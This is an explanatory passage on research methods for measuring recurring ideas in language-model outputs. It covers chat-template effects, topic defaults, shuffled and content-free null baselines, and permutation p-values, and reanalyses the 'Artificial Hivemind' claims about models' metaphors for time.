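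A chat program wraps the user's question in a chat template before passing it to the model. The template contains markers that show where each turn begins and ends and whether the user or the assistant is speaking, and it often includes a system prompt. All responses in a prompt family normally share the same template, so varying the wording of the question does not test the template's effect.

In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) compared responses to the full template with responses to the bare instruction. They tested five instruction-tuned models at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9 on nine tasks, which ranged from answering everyday questions to finishing stories and recommending books. Responses were more diverse without the template in 41 of the 45 model-task combinations. For example, removing the template doubled the average distance between the embeddings of Llama 3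 8B's short-story completions, from 0.19 to 0.38. In another test, a request for random news produced headlines about sport, health and politics without the template, but the headlines were overwhelmingly about science with it.

Yun and colleagues also removed the template piece by piece. Replacing its special markers with meaningless ones helped only a little. Plain-text labels for the user and the assistant still gave less varied responses than the instruction alone. With the template, the models' next-token probabilities were more concentrated over the 50 tokens measured, and raising the temperature increased diversity less than it did without it. A researcher who raises the temperature and still finds the same concepts may therefore be seeing the effect of the template. Telling the model to be creative did not reliably help either. On one story task, it raised a small Llama model's score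 from 0.20 to 0.23, compared with 0.38 for the bare instruction.

These models learned to answer questions inside a template, so the bare instruction is not a neutral baseline. Without the template, they may ignore part of the request, and poor answers can be varied too. When Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the template and then left it out, the model's score on a test of following instructions fell from 0.31 to 0.16. They also trained a version on plain instructions from the start. On several tasks, its responses were about as diverse as the template-trained model's responses to the bare instruction, but on two of the three story tasks they were almost as uniform as with the template. The template's markers therefore can't be the whole cause of the uniformity. Some of the added variety may come from giving a model a format it did not see in fine-tuning.

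Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, repeated the comparison with the request for a metaphor about time, collecting 50 responses from each of 14 models. Most of the metaphors were about a river or a weaver when the models used chat templates, but were more varied without them and included a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow. The models, temperature and top-p were the same in both conditions, so the dominance of the river depended at least partly on the template. Like the cheerful opening in the base-model experiment, the template seems to elicit an assistant's usual answer.

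### What models write without a topic

Kwon and Zou's main experiment also removed the topic. They gave 16 open models only a short opening, such as "Actually," or "Let's break this down.", with no template, and let them continue for up to 4,096 tokens. They used 36 openings in six styles and generated 16,000 texts with each model, 256,000 in total. Another model then labelled each text with a subject.

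The texts covered a wide range of subjects, but their frequency varied by model family. The two GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of their texts and mathematics in 24.6%. Llama models most often produced literature (9.1%), followed by texts on psychology and philosophy. Religious texts made up 4.6% of DeepSeek models' output, compared with less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS. Qwen models often wrote multiple-choice exam questions, and Kwon and Zou suspect that such questions were common in the models' training data.

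The exact percentages depend on the labelling, since three models assigned the same subject to only 63% of a large sample of the texts. But all three labelled more than half of the GPT-OSS texts as programming or mathematics. Kwon and Zou also found a similar pattern in both halves when they split the openings of each style in two.

None of these favourite subjects is close to universal. Even the most common subject in the GPT-OSS texts appears in just over a quarter of them, so a soft core with a threshold of 80% would contain no subjects. Yet a simple classifier could identify the family from the embedding of a single text 80.4% of the time, compared with about 44% for always guessing Qwen, the largest family. A search for a semantic core can therefore miss a model's strong and recognisable tendencies.

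The prompt still influenced what the models wrote about when it specified no topic. Article-style openings, such as "This article presents," led to more text about medicine and biology, while conversational ones led to more about mathematics and programming. Adding a chat template changed the task, because the models often responded to the opening by asking what the user wanted to discuss. These topic preferences do not measure ability. GPT-OSS models wrote about law in less than 0.2% of their texts, but Kwon and Zou note that they are not necessarily worse than the others on legal benchmarks.

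### Defaults as facts about the model and the set-up

A default depends on both the model and the set-up, and changing only one of them shows its effect. With the same opening words and decoding settings, Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its metaphors, while OLMo 3 compared it to a thief in 85%, so this difference comes from the models. But Llama 3.1 gave much more varied answers when the words "Sure! Happy to help." were removed from the prompt and nothing else changed, so the set-up explains that difference.

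The 87% figure therefore describes Llama 3.1 under particular conditions. The model's weights determine how it continues that text, and another model's weights lead to a different continuation. The experiment doesn't show that Llama 3.1 generally thinks of time as a river, because the same weights produce mostly other images when the prompt contains other examples.

Most people use a chat model through its template, so a default that appears only with the template still describes the answers they get. However, it is weaker evidence of what the model learned about the subject in general. A default that appears in every response only at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9 depends on sampling settings that other researchers may not use.

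The friendship researcher could therefore find "trust" in 20 out of 20 responses even if its probability is 0.80. She can check by sampling many more responses at a temperature of 1 with no top-p limit. If "trust" then appears in about 80% of them, the stricter settings had turned a strong tendency into a full count. If it still appears in all of them, those settings don't explain the result, but the template or any stage of training still could. When a company fixes the settings and adds a system prompt that she can't see, she can only describe the default behaviour of the whole product.

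## What do shuffled prompts and other null baselines test?

The friendship researcher found "support" and "trust" in all 20 responses, but she can't interpret that count until she knows how much overlap to expect if her hypothesis is false. That expected overlap is the null baseline, and she gets it by rearranging her data or by collecting new responses under changed conditions.

A good baseline keeps everything the same except the cause under test. If a researcher suspects the word "support" in her prompt, she should remove it and keep the same model, decoding settings, subject and codebook. If she instead compared her 20 responses with 20 pages of random letters, the responses would share far more concepts, but she couldn't tell why, because the pages differ from them in every way. A baseline can also change too little. If rearranging the data never changes how often "trust" appears, its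 count in the real data can never exceed the baseline.

### What "shuffled prompts" can mean

If someone reports that a core "survived shuffling", the first question is what they shuffled, because whatever remains after any shuffle does not depend on what that shuffle broke.

| What the researcher moves | What stays | What breaks | If the core or overlap is still there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words within each prompt | The prompt's vocabulary | Word order and grammar | The words were enough, or the model worked out the question |
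| Responses, to prompts on other subjects | Every response and every prompt | The link between a response and its question | The concepts are general habits of answering |
| Concepts, from one model to another | The question and the pool of concepts | The link between a model and its concepts | The models agree no more than coincidence would explain |
| Bytes within each response | Length and the count of each byte | Every word | The similarity came from the mix of letters and symbols |
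| Marks in the incidence table | Row and column totals | Which concepts occur together | Nothing, because this shuffle cannot change a core |

### Scrambling the words of a prompt

The most literal kind of shuffled prompt has its words in random order. "What does a good friend do to support you?" might become "support a do friend What you to good does". This is a poor test for an echo because the prompt still contains "support". If the concept still appears in all 20 responses, the word may have been enough to produce it without a grammatical question.

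The model may also have worked out the original question from the shuffled prompt, as most readers could. A capable chat model would probably answer as if the prompt were intact, in which case shuffling removed very little of the prompt's meaning. The researcher can check by asking the model, in separate conversations, to rewrite each shuffled prompt as a normal question and counting how often it recovers the original.

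Scrambling a prompt greatly changes the wording of responses from smaller and older models. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) had the model Pythia 6.9B continue fragments of ordinary English text. They then removed every token the model didn't need to produce the same continuation, and shuffled the rest. They compared the new continuations with the originals using BLEU, which scores the overlap in short word sequences from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.02 for Pythia 6.9B and between 0.01 and 0.03 for five other models with up to 12 billion parameters.

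Two responses can share a theme and still have a BLEU score near zero. "You can tell her anything" and "he keeps every secret" share no words, but the friendship researcher would count both as "trust". The prompts were also unusually sensitive to shuffling, since they contained only tokens the model needed. The experiment shows that word order affected what these models wrote, but not whether a core of recurring concepts would survive shuffling.

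A core that disappears when the prompt is scrambled is also hard to interpret. The model may have asked what the user meant, and such a reply would contain neither "support" nor "trust".

### Moving responses to other prompts

Another method keeps the texts unchanged but mixes responses to different questions. The researcher takes 20 responses by the same model to prompts on 20 different subjects and looks for a core of shared concepts. If "communication" or "balance" appears in nearly all of them, the model tends to use it whatever the subject. A concept that doesn't recur in the mixed set is more specific, but it could still be an echo of the prompt, a default for that subject or part of any sensible answer.

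The choice of other subjects determines how much this test can show. "Trust" will almost certainly be more common in responses about friendship than in responses about car repair, simply because friendship involves people. A comparison with responses about colleagues is more informative, because both sets concern human relationships and only the type of relationship differs.

She can also check an echo score by pairing each response with a prompt on another subject. Suppose that 30% of the concepts in her responses closely resemble a word in their own prompt, and 10% resemble a word in the swapped prompt. The 10% is the rate of matches without any echo, which leaves 20 percentage points to explain. Those matches may still occur because the response and its own prompt share a subject, rather than because the response repeats the prompt's words.

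If she shuffles responses only among her four friendship prompts, the core stays the same, because she counts it over all 20 responses. This shuffle can only test whether a concept depends on particular wordings. "Humour" appears in nine responses. Suppose all nine answer just two of the four prompts. If the wording made no difference, a random shuffle would put all nine under only two prompts, whichever two they were, about once in 2,800 times, so the wording probably affects "humour". The shuffle can't test this for "trust", because it appears five times under every prompt however she rearranges the responses.

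### Shuffling concepts across models

To calculate the signal-to-chance ratio in CHOIR, Wigler and Tsfasman randomly permuted the assignment of concepts across the nine models 1,000 times for each question and measured the overlap between models each time. A ratio of 2 means the models agreed twice as much as they did on average in these shuffles. The table gives the results by question width.

| Width | Questions | Questions with a ratio above 1 | Mean ratio | Mean observed overlap |
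|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widest | 13 | 9 | 1.09 | 0.031 |
| Wide | 28 | 26 | 1.32 | 0.057 |
| Middle | 35 | 34 | 1.92 | 0.135 |
| Narrowest | 24 | 24 | 6.52 | 0.239 |

Wigler and Tsfasman describe agreement on 93 of the 100 questions as above chance. They count any ratio above 1, however small the margin, so 93 is not the number of statistically significant results. If the models' answers were unrelated, the ratio would be above 1 for roughly half the questions. A count of 93 is far too high for that, so there is strong evidence of agreement overall. The evidence is not strong for the widest questions, such as those asking for a meaning of life or a metaphor about time. The ratio was above 1 for 9 of those 13 questions, and unrelated answers would produce a count at least that high about 13% of the time. The ratio rises steeply toward narrow questions partly because the overlap that raises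 it also lowers the width score.

Beating this baseline makes coincidence an unlikely explanation for the agreement. Prompt wording and narrow questions remain possible causes, because all nine models answered the same question and the shuffle moves concepts only between those answers. If a cue word leads every model to rank the same concept first, the observed overlap is high and the shuffle breaks up the match, so the ratio rises. The ratio also rises if the question has few good answers. For example, one Infinity-Chat prompt asks for another way to say "I didn't enjoy it", and nine competent writers working independently would produce overlapping lists. To rule out the question as the cause, a researcher needs a comparison that uses the same question, such as answers from people or responses that express different ideas.

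The ratio depends heavily on how the shuffle works. Suppose two models both answer "trust, support, humour" in that order, and the codebook has 30 concepts. Their rank-biased overlap, averaged over three depths as before, is 1. If the shuffle only changes the order within each list, the two lists still contain the same concepts, the expected overlap is 0.64, and the ratio is 1.6. If the shuffle gives each model three concepts drawn at random from the codebook, the expected overlap is 0.064 and the ratio is 15.6. The same responses produce both ratios, so ratios from different studies are comparable only if the researchers shuffled in the same way.

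Wigler and Tsfasman also used the same data to test whether the models differ. They randomly shuffled the links between models and concepts, keeping the number of items from each model fixed. In all 97 questions that they could analyse, the real link was stronger than chance at the 5% level, meaning that some models favoured particular concepts. This is compatible with the agreement on 93 questions. If all nine models list "trust" and only three list "humour", they both agree and differ more than coincidence would explain.

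Shuffling can also correct a wrong estimate of chance accuracy. In the experiment with five invented personality profiles, a classifier that compared all the models' outputs together identified the right profile only 10.1% of the time, half the rate of guessing. Guessing is the wrong baseline here because the classifier's choices depended mostly on which model had written the answers. When Wigler and Tsfasman shuffled the profile labels within each model and ran the same classifier, it was right only 2.4% of the time on average, so the profiles did have a detectable effect.

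### Shuffling the bytes of a response

A shuffle can go as far as destroying every word. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how well their responses to the Infinity-Chat questions compress together. A compression program saves space by exploiting patterns that recur, so two texts with many sequences in common take up less space together than they do separately. The measure of distance was

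NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

where C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together. A low value means that they share a lot of structure.

Two texts can also score as similar just because they use the same letters and punctuation in similar proportions. To separate this effect from shared sequences, Tieman and Markou made 20 copies of each response with its bytes in random order. Computers store an English letter as one byte and an accented letter or an emoji as several, which the shuffle can separate. Each copy keeps the original's length and byte counts but not its sentences. They then used the distances between these copies to predict the distances between the real responses, and kept the part of the real distances that the prediction did not account for.

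The correction changed some comparisons. Two pairs of models had almost the same raw distance, 0.675 and 0.678. After the correction, the first pair was closer than its mix of bytes predicted (−0.047) and the second was further apart (+0.013). This baseline suits Tieman and Markou's question of whether the order of the text carries information about how models differ. On ten other benchmarks, pairs with larger corrected distances tended to share fewer errors, but the association was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.216 after allowing for similarity of meaning and for ability.

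The same shuffle would be useless as a baseline for a semantic core. An extractor should find no concepts in a string of random bytes, so any set of responses that shares even one concept will beat this baseline, and the friendship researcher would learn only that her responses consist of words.

### Swapping marks in the incidence table

In data mining, Gionis and colleagues (2007) used swap randomisation to test patterns in tables of zeros and ones, which include incidence tables. If one response contains "honesty" but not "loyalty", and another contains "loyalty" but not "honesty", the program can swap these marks, so that the first response now has only "loyalty" and the second only "honesty" of the two. It repeats this many times with randomly chosen pairs of rows and columns. The number of concepts in each response and the number of responses containing each concept stay the same.

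Shuffling each concept's column independently, in a table with one row per response, tests whether concepts occur together more often than their frequencies would suggest. Suppose that honesty and loyalty each appear in 10 of 20 responses and that nine responses contain both. Shuffling would produce five such responses on average, and nine or more only about once in 1,800 shuffles. But the pattern could also arise because ten of the responses are long and mention nearly everything. Swap randomisation allows for this by keeping the number of concepts in each response fixed.

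Swap randomisation can't test whether a single concept is universal. "Trust" has a mark in all 20 rows, and a swap needs a row where the mark is missing, so the "trust" column is the same in every shuffled table as in the real one. The strict core and any soft core also stay the same, because they depend only on the column totals, which swaps preserve.

Letting the column totals vary creates the opposite problem. Suppose each response contains 8 of the 40 concepts in the codebook, and the program places those eight marks at random. The chance that a given concept appears in all 20 responses is 0.2^20, or about one in 100 trillion. The friendship core beats this baseline easily, but only because the baseline gives trust the same chance of appearing in a response about friendship as any other concept in the codebook, which is obviously false even without a test.

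### Prompts with the content taken out

A researcher can also replace the content of a prompt with something that should carry no information and see what the model writes. This idea comes from work on classification, where *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) examined prompts that contain a few solved examples followed by a new case. A model given such a prompt may favour one label whatever the new case is, and this bias changes with the choice, order and format of the examples. To measure it, the researchers replaced the new case in turn with "N/A", a mask marker and an empty string, and averaged the model's label probabilities over the three. They used this average to correct the probabilities for real cases, a method they called contextual calibration.

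Suppose a model labels "N/A" as "positive" with probability 0.7 and "negative" with probability 0.3, but gives a real film review probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.86 for "positive" and 1.33 for "negative". The corrected label is "negative" because the review made "positive" less likely than it was with no review.

An input that looks empty can still influence the answer. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which a model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. When "N/A" replaced both the question and the sentence, the model leaned toward saying that the sentence contained the answer, probably because the two texts were identical. Using random words instead of "N/A" did not remove the bias on this task.

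The friendship researcher would face a similar problem if she asked "What does a good N/A do to support you?" The question still contains "support", and "good" still prompts the model for virtues. A chat model might also reply that something is missing from the question, so "clarification" could appear in all 20 responses. If the model answered and mentioned trust every time, she would know that it can produce the concept without the word "friend", but the rest of the question could still have prompted it.

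### The strange definitions of an empty string

A 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, *What’s up with all the non-Mormons?*, used an empty prompt as a comparison in a study of recurring definitions. A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. In the main experiment, the author picked random points that did not match any token's embedding, inserted them into a sentence of the form "A typical definition of … would be", and had 16 base models complete it. The definitions often concerned people who do or don't belong to a group, small round things, and holes.

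Readers of an earlier post suspected an artefact because most of the invented points were much nearer to or further from the average embedding than real tokens are, which could disrupt a rescaling step inside the model. The author therefore also asked for a definition of an empty string, using a prompt that contains only ordinary tokens. With greedy decoding, 13 of the 16 models still defined it as a person who is, or is not, a member of something. Two of the Pythia models defined it as a person outside the Mormon church.

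The comparison shows that definitions about group membership appear even without the invented points. The author takes this as evidence of something that many models share, but does not explain it. A simpler reading is that the sentence around the empty string produced much of the pattern. That sentence is a request for a dictionary definition, and many definitions of nouns have the form "a person who" or "a thing that". The position of a point also mattered somewhat, because group membership was less dominant at the distances where real tokens lie.

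Small changes to the surrounding sentence could change the definition completely. In a separate test at temperature 0, the base version of GPT-4 gave the same definition, a person who is not a member of the clergy, for 11 wordings of the prompt, including one that began "According to the dictionary". When the prompt began "According to my dictionary", the model gave the definition "to make a hole in something". The first 11 wordings alone would have produced a strict core, but adding the twelfth would have left that core empty.

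When the prompt contained the definition up to the word "Church", in double quotation marks, GPT-4 completed it with the Mormon church in over 30% of outputs at a temperature of 0.5. It never did so with single quotation marks. The blank was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the change.

The 16 models are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because seven are different sizes of Pythia and four are versions of OpenLLaMA, and models from one family may share training data as well as design. Greedy decoding can't show how likely each output was. One commenter suggested that low temperature had caused the oddly specific definitions and predicted more representative ones at a temperature of 1, but the post does not test this. GPT-4 still mentioned holes at a temperature of 0.33, though the author says that a batch of 100 outputs usually contained only a handful of relevant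 examples. A concept can therefore recur across many models and prompts and still be far too rare to belong to a core.

### What happened to "support" and "trust"

The friendship researcher needs two comparisons, each of which changes one thing. For the first, she rewrites her prompts without "support" or a close synonym:

- What does a good friend do for you?
- How do close friends treat each other?
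- What makes a friendship last?
- Describe a good friendship.

She again samples five responses to each, with the same model, settings and codebook. In these invented results, "support" falls from 20 responses to 6, while "trust" falls from 20 to 19.

"Support" was therefore mainly an echo of the prompts. The model brings it up unprompted in about 30% of answers, but it was in the strict core because the researcher had put the word in every prompt. "Trust" hardly depends on having "support" in the prompt. The questions don't require it either, since many people answered them without mentioning trust.

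For the second comparison, she keeps the new wordings but asks about colleagues instead of friends. "Trust" appears in 17 of the 20 responses. If it were equally common in both sets, chance would produce a gap at least this large in favour of friendship about 30% of the time, even treating the responses as independent. With only 20 responses per set, she can't rule out a moderate difference, but 17 out of 20 is enough to show that "trust" is not specific to friendship. It is a generic default, a concept this model usually includes when it describes a good relationship between people.

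Shuffling the original 20 responses would have produced neither result. All 20 were about friendship and answered prompts that contained "support", so rearranging them could not show what the model writes when the prompt omits that word or asks about another subject.

### How small can the p-value be?

A researcher who uses a shuffle usually also wants to know how often chance alone would produce a result like hers. She shuffles the data m times and counts the number of shuffles, b, with a result at least as extreme as the real one. The permutation p-value is

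p = (b + 1)/(m + 1)

The 1 added to both numbers represents the real data, which are one of the possible arrangements. It also prevents a p-value of zero, which no finite number of shuffles could justify. If none of 1,000 shuffles matches the real result, p is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. More shuffles can lower this limit, but only if there are enough different arrangements.

The friendship researcher has very few wordings, but she wants to know whether removing the word "support" also lowers the count for wordings she hasn't tried. The table shows invented results for her experiment, broken down by wording, with five responses in each cell.

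| Wording | "Support", with the cue | "Support", without it | "Trust", with the cue | "Trust", without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

If the cue had no effect, the labels "with" and "without" would be interchangeable within each pair of prompts. Swapping or keeping the labels in each of the four pairs gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible arrangements. The count for "support" fell in all four pairs, so the real arrangement has a larger drop than any of the other 15, and the exact one-sided p-value is 1/16, or 0.0625.

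No result from four pairs can have a lower p-value in this test. Sampling 5,000 responses per prompt instead of five would make each count more precise, but there would still be only 16 ways to assign the labels. Drawing 1,000 random shuffles doesn't help either, because about 62 will match the real arrangement, so p will again be about 0.06. For "trust", three of the four pairs show no difference, so swapping their labels changes nothing. Half of the arrangements are as extreme as the real one, so p is 0.5.

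She could get a much smaller p-value for "support" by shuffling individual responses within each pair. With random shuffling, the chance that all the responses without "support" would fall on the cue-free side in every pair is about one in 250,000. That test is valid for the narrower claim that the cue made a difference with these four wordings. It treats the wordings as fixed, so it doesn't measure how much they might differ from others she could have written.

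To support the broader claim, she needs more wordings. If the count fell in all five pairs, the p-value would be 1/32, or about 0.03. With six pairs, the number in which Wigler and Tsfasman removed cue words, the lowest possible p-value is 1/64. She would need at least seven pairs to get below 0.01. She could divide the 20 responses she can collect per condition among ten wordings, with two responses each, which would lower the minimum p-value to 1/1,024.

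## Do published findings of shared ideas survive harder baselines?

The friendship researcher's results are invented, but the same questions apply to two published findings about real models. The first is that different models give much the same answers to open questions, and the second is that they describe a state of attending to themselves in similar words. How strong each finding looks depends heavily on what the researchers compared it with.

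### The Artificial Hivemind

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) selected about 26,000 open-ended questions from real conversations with chatbots. This dataset, Infinity-Chat, is the source of the 100 questions that Wigler and Tsfasman later used. Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 100 of the dataset's questions to more than 70 models, and the main paper covers 25 of these models. Each answered every question 50 times, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9.

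They measured the cosine similarity between response embeddings and, for each model and question, averaged it over all pairs of the 50 responses. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, while pairs drawn at random from the whole collection scored only 0.1 to 0.2. Responses to the same question from two different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the models.

Some answers matched word for word. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". The researchers called this pattern of repetition the Artificial Hivemind and warned that people who keep reading similar answers may come to think more alike.

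Their main example was a request for a metaphor about time. The 25 models wrote 1,250 responses in total, and the researchers plotted the embeddings on a two-dimensional chart using principal component analysis, which keeps the two directions in which the embeddings vary most. The chart showed a large cluster of responses that compared time to a river and a smaller one that compared it to a weaver, suggesting that the responses contained only about two distinct ideas.

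### One common image and many rare ones

Schaeffer and colleagues tested that description on their own 750 metaphors, in which the river dominated, and on 2,150 of the original responses, which Jiang and colleagues shared with them. Those 2,150 came from 43 open models, so they are a different set from the 1,250 on the chart.

A language model, Claude Fable 5, read the responses in batches and recorded what each one compared time to. Because it worked from the text, the result does not depend on embeddings. A separate run labelled 100 responses from each set without seeing the earlier labels. The two sets of labels agreed on whether the river was present in all 100 of the new responses and 98 of the original ones. Because this check also used a language model, it does not show whether people would have sorted the responses the same way.

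| Image | New responses (15 models) | Original responses (43 models) |
|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% | 1.3% |
| Thief | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| Weaver | 13.6% | 3.3% |
| Number of different images | 37 | 144 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some responses contain several images. The river is the only common image among many uncommon ones. The weaver is not a second main idea in either set, and in the original responses it is rarer than the thief.

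A few models that answered with lists of suggestions supplied most of these rare images. In the original responses, 66 of the 144 images occur only in answers from one model, QwQ-32B-Preview. Of the new responses, 132 offered a choice of metaphors, and 26 of the 37 images appear only in such lists. Among the 617 responses that settled on one metaphor, the river's share rises to 85.1%, and the next most common image has 5.2%.

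The correction makes the models look more repetitive about time, because they had one dominant idea instead of two. The river would be in the soft core of the original responses at a 90% threshold, but not of the new ones. The two sets used slightly different prompts, one asking for a metaphor "about time" and the other "involving time", but the river dominated both.

A summary number can fail to distinguish one dominant idea from two equal ones. The effective number of images, which is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of their shares, equals 2 when two images are equally common. It is 1.86 for the 617 single-metaphor responses, so someone who saw only that number might conclude there were two clusters.

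The number of clusters in the embeddings varies with the method and its settings, so it can't establish which ideas the responses share either. On the original responses, one clustering method found 42 or 44 clusters, depending on how many dimensions of the embeddings it used, while two others found 5 and 4. With coarser settings, those two each found two. A two-dimensional plot of these responses kept only 18–19% of the variation in the embeddings. The labels are better evidence of shared ideas because anyone can check a label against the text.

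Time was also a favourable example. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors about 11 other topics, chosen before they collected any data. Claude Fable 5 then labelled each response with one idea, in two samples of 100 responses per topic. The table shows the average share of the most common idea for four topics, and the mean similarity of all 750 responses, calculated from the published diversity scores. The share for time cannot be compared with the river's 80.5%, because this labelling followed different rules.

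| Topic | Share with the most common idea | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 68% | 0.70 |
| Friendship | 36% | 0.67 |
| Hope | 24% | 0.68 |
| Nature | 23% | 0.60 |

The most common idea about time was nearly three times as common as the most common idea about hope, but the mean similarity was almost the same for both topics. A researcher who saw only the similarity scores would conclude that the models' responses had nearly as much in common for hope as for time.

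### A baseline of different ideas

The random pairs in the original paper were an easy baseline. One response in such a pair might introduce an invented religion while the other explains what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen. The two responses share no subject, vocabulary or format. Any writer who stays on topic will produce answers more alike than these, even if every answer contains a new idea.

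Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a harder baseline of pairs of responses that answer the same question with different ideas. For example, one response might compare time to a river and the other to a thief. Both are metaphors about time, in the same language and of roughly the same length, so their similarity shows how alike responses are just because they answer the same question.

They found such pairs among the original responses in two ways. For 50 questions, they clustered the embeddings and paired responses from different clusters. This method is partly circular because it uses the same embeddings to form the clusters and to measure similarity. So for 15 questions, Claude Fable 5 sorted 100 responses to each question by their core idea, using only the text.

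| Pairs of responses | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 0.11 | – | about 0.05% |
| Same question, different ideas (sorted by the language model) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same question, different ideas (sorted by clustering) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same question, any ideas | – | 81% | 61% |

A similarity above 0.8 is weak evidence that two responses share an idea. The average similarity of 0.71 between some pairs of models is no higher than the typical score for two different ideas. But pairs of responses to the same question in general exceed 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so an effect remains.

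That effect shows that models often repeat ideas, but not that they do so unusually often. Same-question pairs include pairs of responses that share an idea, which the baseline excludes by design. Any collection in which some ideas recur should therefore exceed that baseline, including one written by people.

The ratio of two to three is also rough. The last row of the table comes from a test in which Jiang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 2 with min-p, a method whose developers say it increases variety. That row measures repetition within single models, while the different-idea pairs came from the pooled responses of 43 models. Jiang and colleagues describe the 61% as a share of pairs, but the chart behind it seems to be built like their main chart, which counts questions by the average similarity of the responses to each one. If so, the ratio compares averages with single pairs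 and could be too high or too low.

The new baseline has weaknesses too. All the responses came from models, so any shared style that makes models' answers to a question more alike would raise the baseline and make the remaining effect look too small. Overly fine labels would do the same, because counting a slow river and a rushing river as different ideas, for example, would put very similar pairs in the baseline.

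No single similarity threshold suits every question. With clustering, the typical similarity of different ideas ranged from 0.26 for one question to 0.90 for another, and it was above 0.8 for 11 of the 50 questions. Even within a question, the similarity score is only a modest guide to whether a pair shares an idea. Given one pair that does and one that doesn't, the sharing pair scores higher about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

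### What would people write?

"Artificial Hivemind" warns that models' answers are narrower than the human writing they may replace. Testing this requires human answers to the same questions, which Jiang and colleagues did not collect. Their 31,250 human judgements were ratings of the models' responses.

The river metaphor shows why comparing models with people matters. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the river is among the oldest human metaphors for time and goes back at least to Heraclitus. If 80% of people also chose it, the models would be reproducing a human habit, but if 20% did, the models would be far more uniform than people. The identical mottos need the same comparison, because people give identical answers too, for example when they complete the phrase "as busy as a".

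The comparison also has to suit the claim. The worry is about many users each receiving an answer they might otherwise have written themselves, so the natural match for 500 model responses is one response from each of 500 people. Asking ten people for 50 metaphors each would be misleading, because people remember what they have written and try not to repeat it, while the model starts afresh each time. The same coders should label both sets without knowing which responses came from the model.

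Answers written by people are becoming hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues paid online workers to answer three prompts in a small pilot, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they did not use them as a baseline. They recommend attention checks and verifying where each text came from. Researchers could also watch people write by hand, though this would limit the number of answers.

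Another of the original measurements has no baseline. For each question, Jiang and colleagues pooled all 1,250 responses, took the 50 most similar to each other and counted how many models had written them. The average was about 8. If every model had a distinct way of answering, all 50 would come from one model, so Jiang and colleagues interpreted 8 as a sign that the models' answers are hard to tell apart.

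Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the other extreme, in which the choice of model makes no difference to the responses. The 50 most similar responses would then be roughly like 50 drawn at random. A given model would be missing from the 50 with a probability of about 0.125, so the expected number of models is 25 × 0.875, or about 22. The observed 8 is closer to 1 than to 22, but neither extreme is a realistic expectation. A useful baseline would be the count for 25 writers known to think differently, all answering the same question. Schaeffer and colleagues leave this to future work.

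### Asking for something less obvious

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried five new versions of the request for a metaphor, which test whether other ideas replace the common one, as they should if it is only a default. They again used 15 models and 12 topics. One version asked for inspiration from an unexpected domain. Another told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and a third told it to think of the metaphor that most language models would write and then choose a different approach.

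All five versions made the pooled embeddings more diverse on average. The poet version had the largest effect, raising the effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which the responses vary, from 43.7 to 120.2. Length can't explain the increase, because the poet's responses were about 26% shorter than the originals.

More varied embeddings could mean new ideas or just new wording, so Claude Fable 5 labelled the ideas in samples of responses to the original request, the poet version and the version that told models to avoid the usual metaphor. The most common idea for a topic appeared in 39% of responses to the original request, 18% of responses to the poet version and 20% of responses to the version that told models to avoid the usual metaphor. The most common idea was rarer with the poet version than with the original request in 23 of 24 comparisons (12 topics, two samples each)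 and tied in the other.

The number of ideas changed much less. The effective number rose from 3.34 to about 4 with both versions, and no test was close to significant (the smallest p-value was 0.39). The labelling could have missed new ideas, because it counted an idea only if at least 10 of the 100 responses contained it. If the poet version had led to 20 new ideas with two responses each, all 40 responses would have counted as unclassifiable. The share of unclassifiable responses rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%, but the labels can't show whether these responses contain rare ideas or are just harder to sort.

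Unclassifiable responses also explain part of the fall in the most common idea's share. Among responses the model could classify, the share fell less, from 48% to about 35%. That is still a clear change, so how much one idea dominates depends partly on how a researcher asks. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether the new metaphors were any good.

### Changes in the original paper

Jiang and colleagues do not appear to have published a separate reply by early October 2026, but they seem to have revised their paper. Schaeffer and colleagues quote its claims that the metaphors "form just two primary clusters" and that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level". In the version online in October 2026, Jiang and colleagues instead describe "two visually prominent regions" in the chart and treat training as one part of a broader approach. They also describe the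 random pairs as "not a matched baseline".

These are three of the points the reanalysis criticises, but the paper doesn't cite the reanalysis, so the changes may have been made for other reasons. The online copy still describes the river and the weaver as a clear pattern and reports the share of averages above 0.8 as evidence of repetition. It acknowledges that embedding similarity may miss some creative variation and that the study doesn't identify the cause of the similarity.

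### Five adjectives from seven models

Berg and colleagues compared much shorter texts. They tested seven models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families under four conditions, with 20 runs per model in each. In three of the conditions, the model first responded to an opening instruction:

- The self-referential instruction told the model to create a "self-referential feedback loop", focus on focus itself, stay with the present state and remain disciplined.
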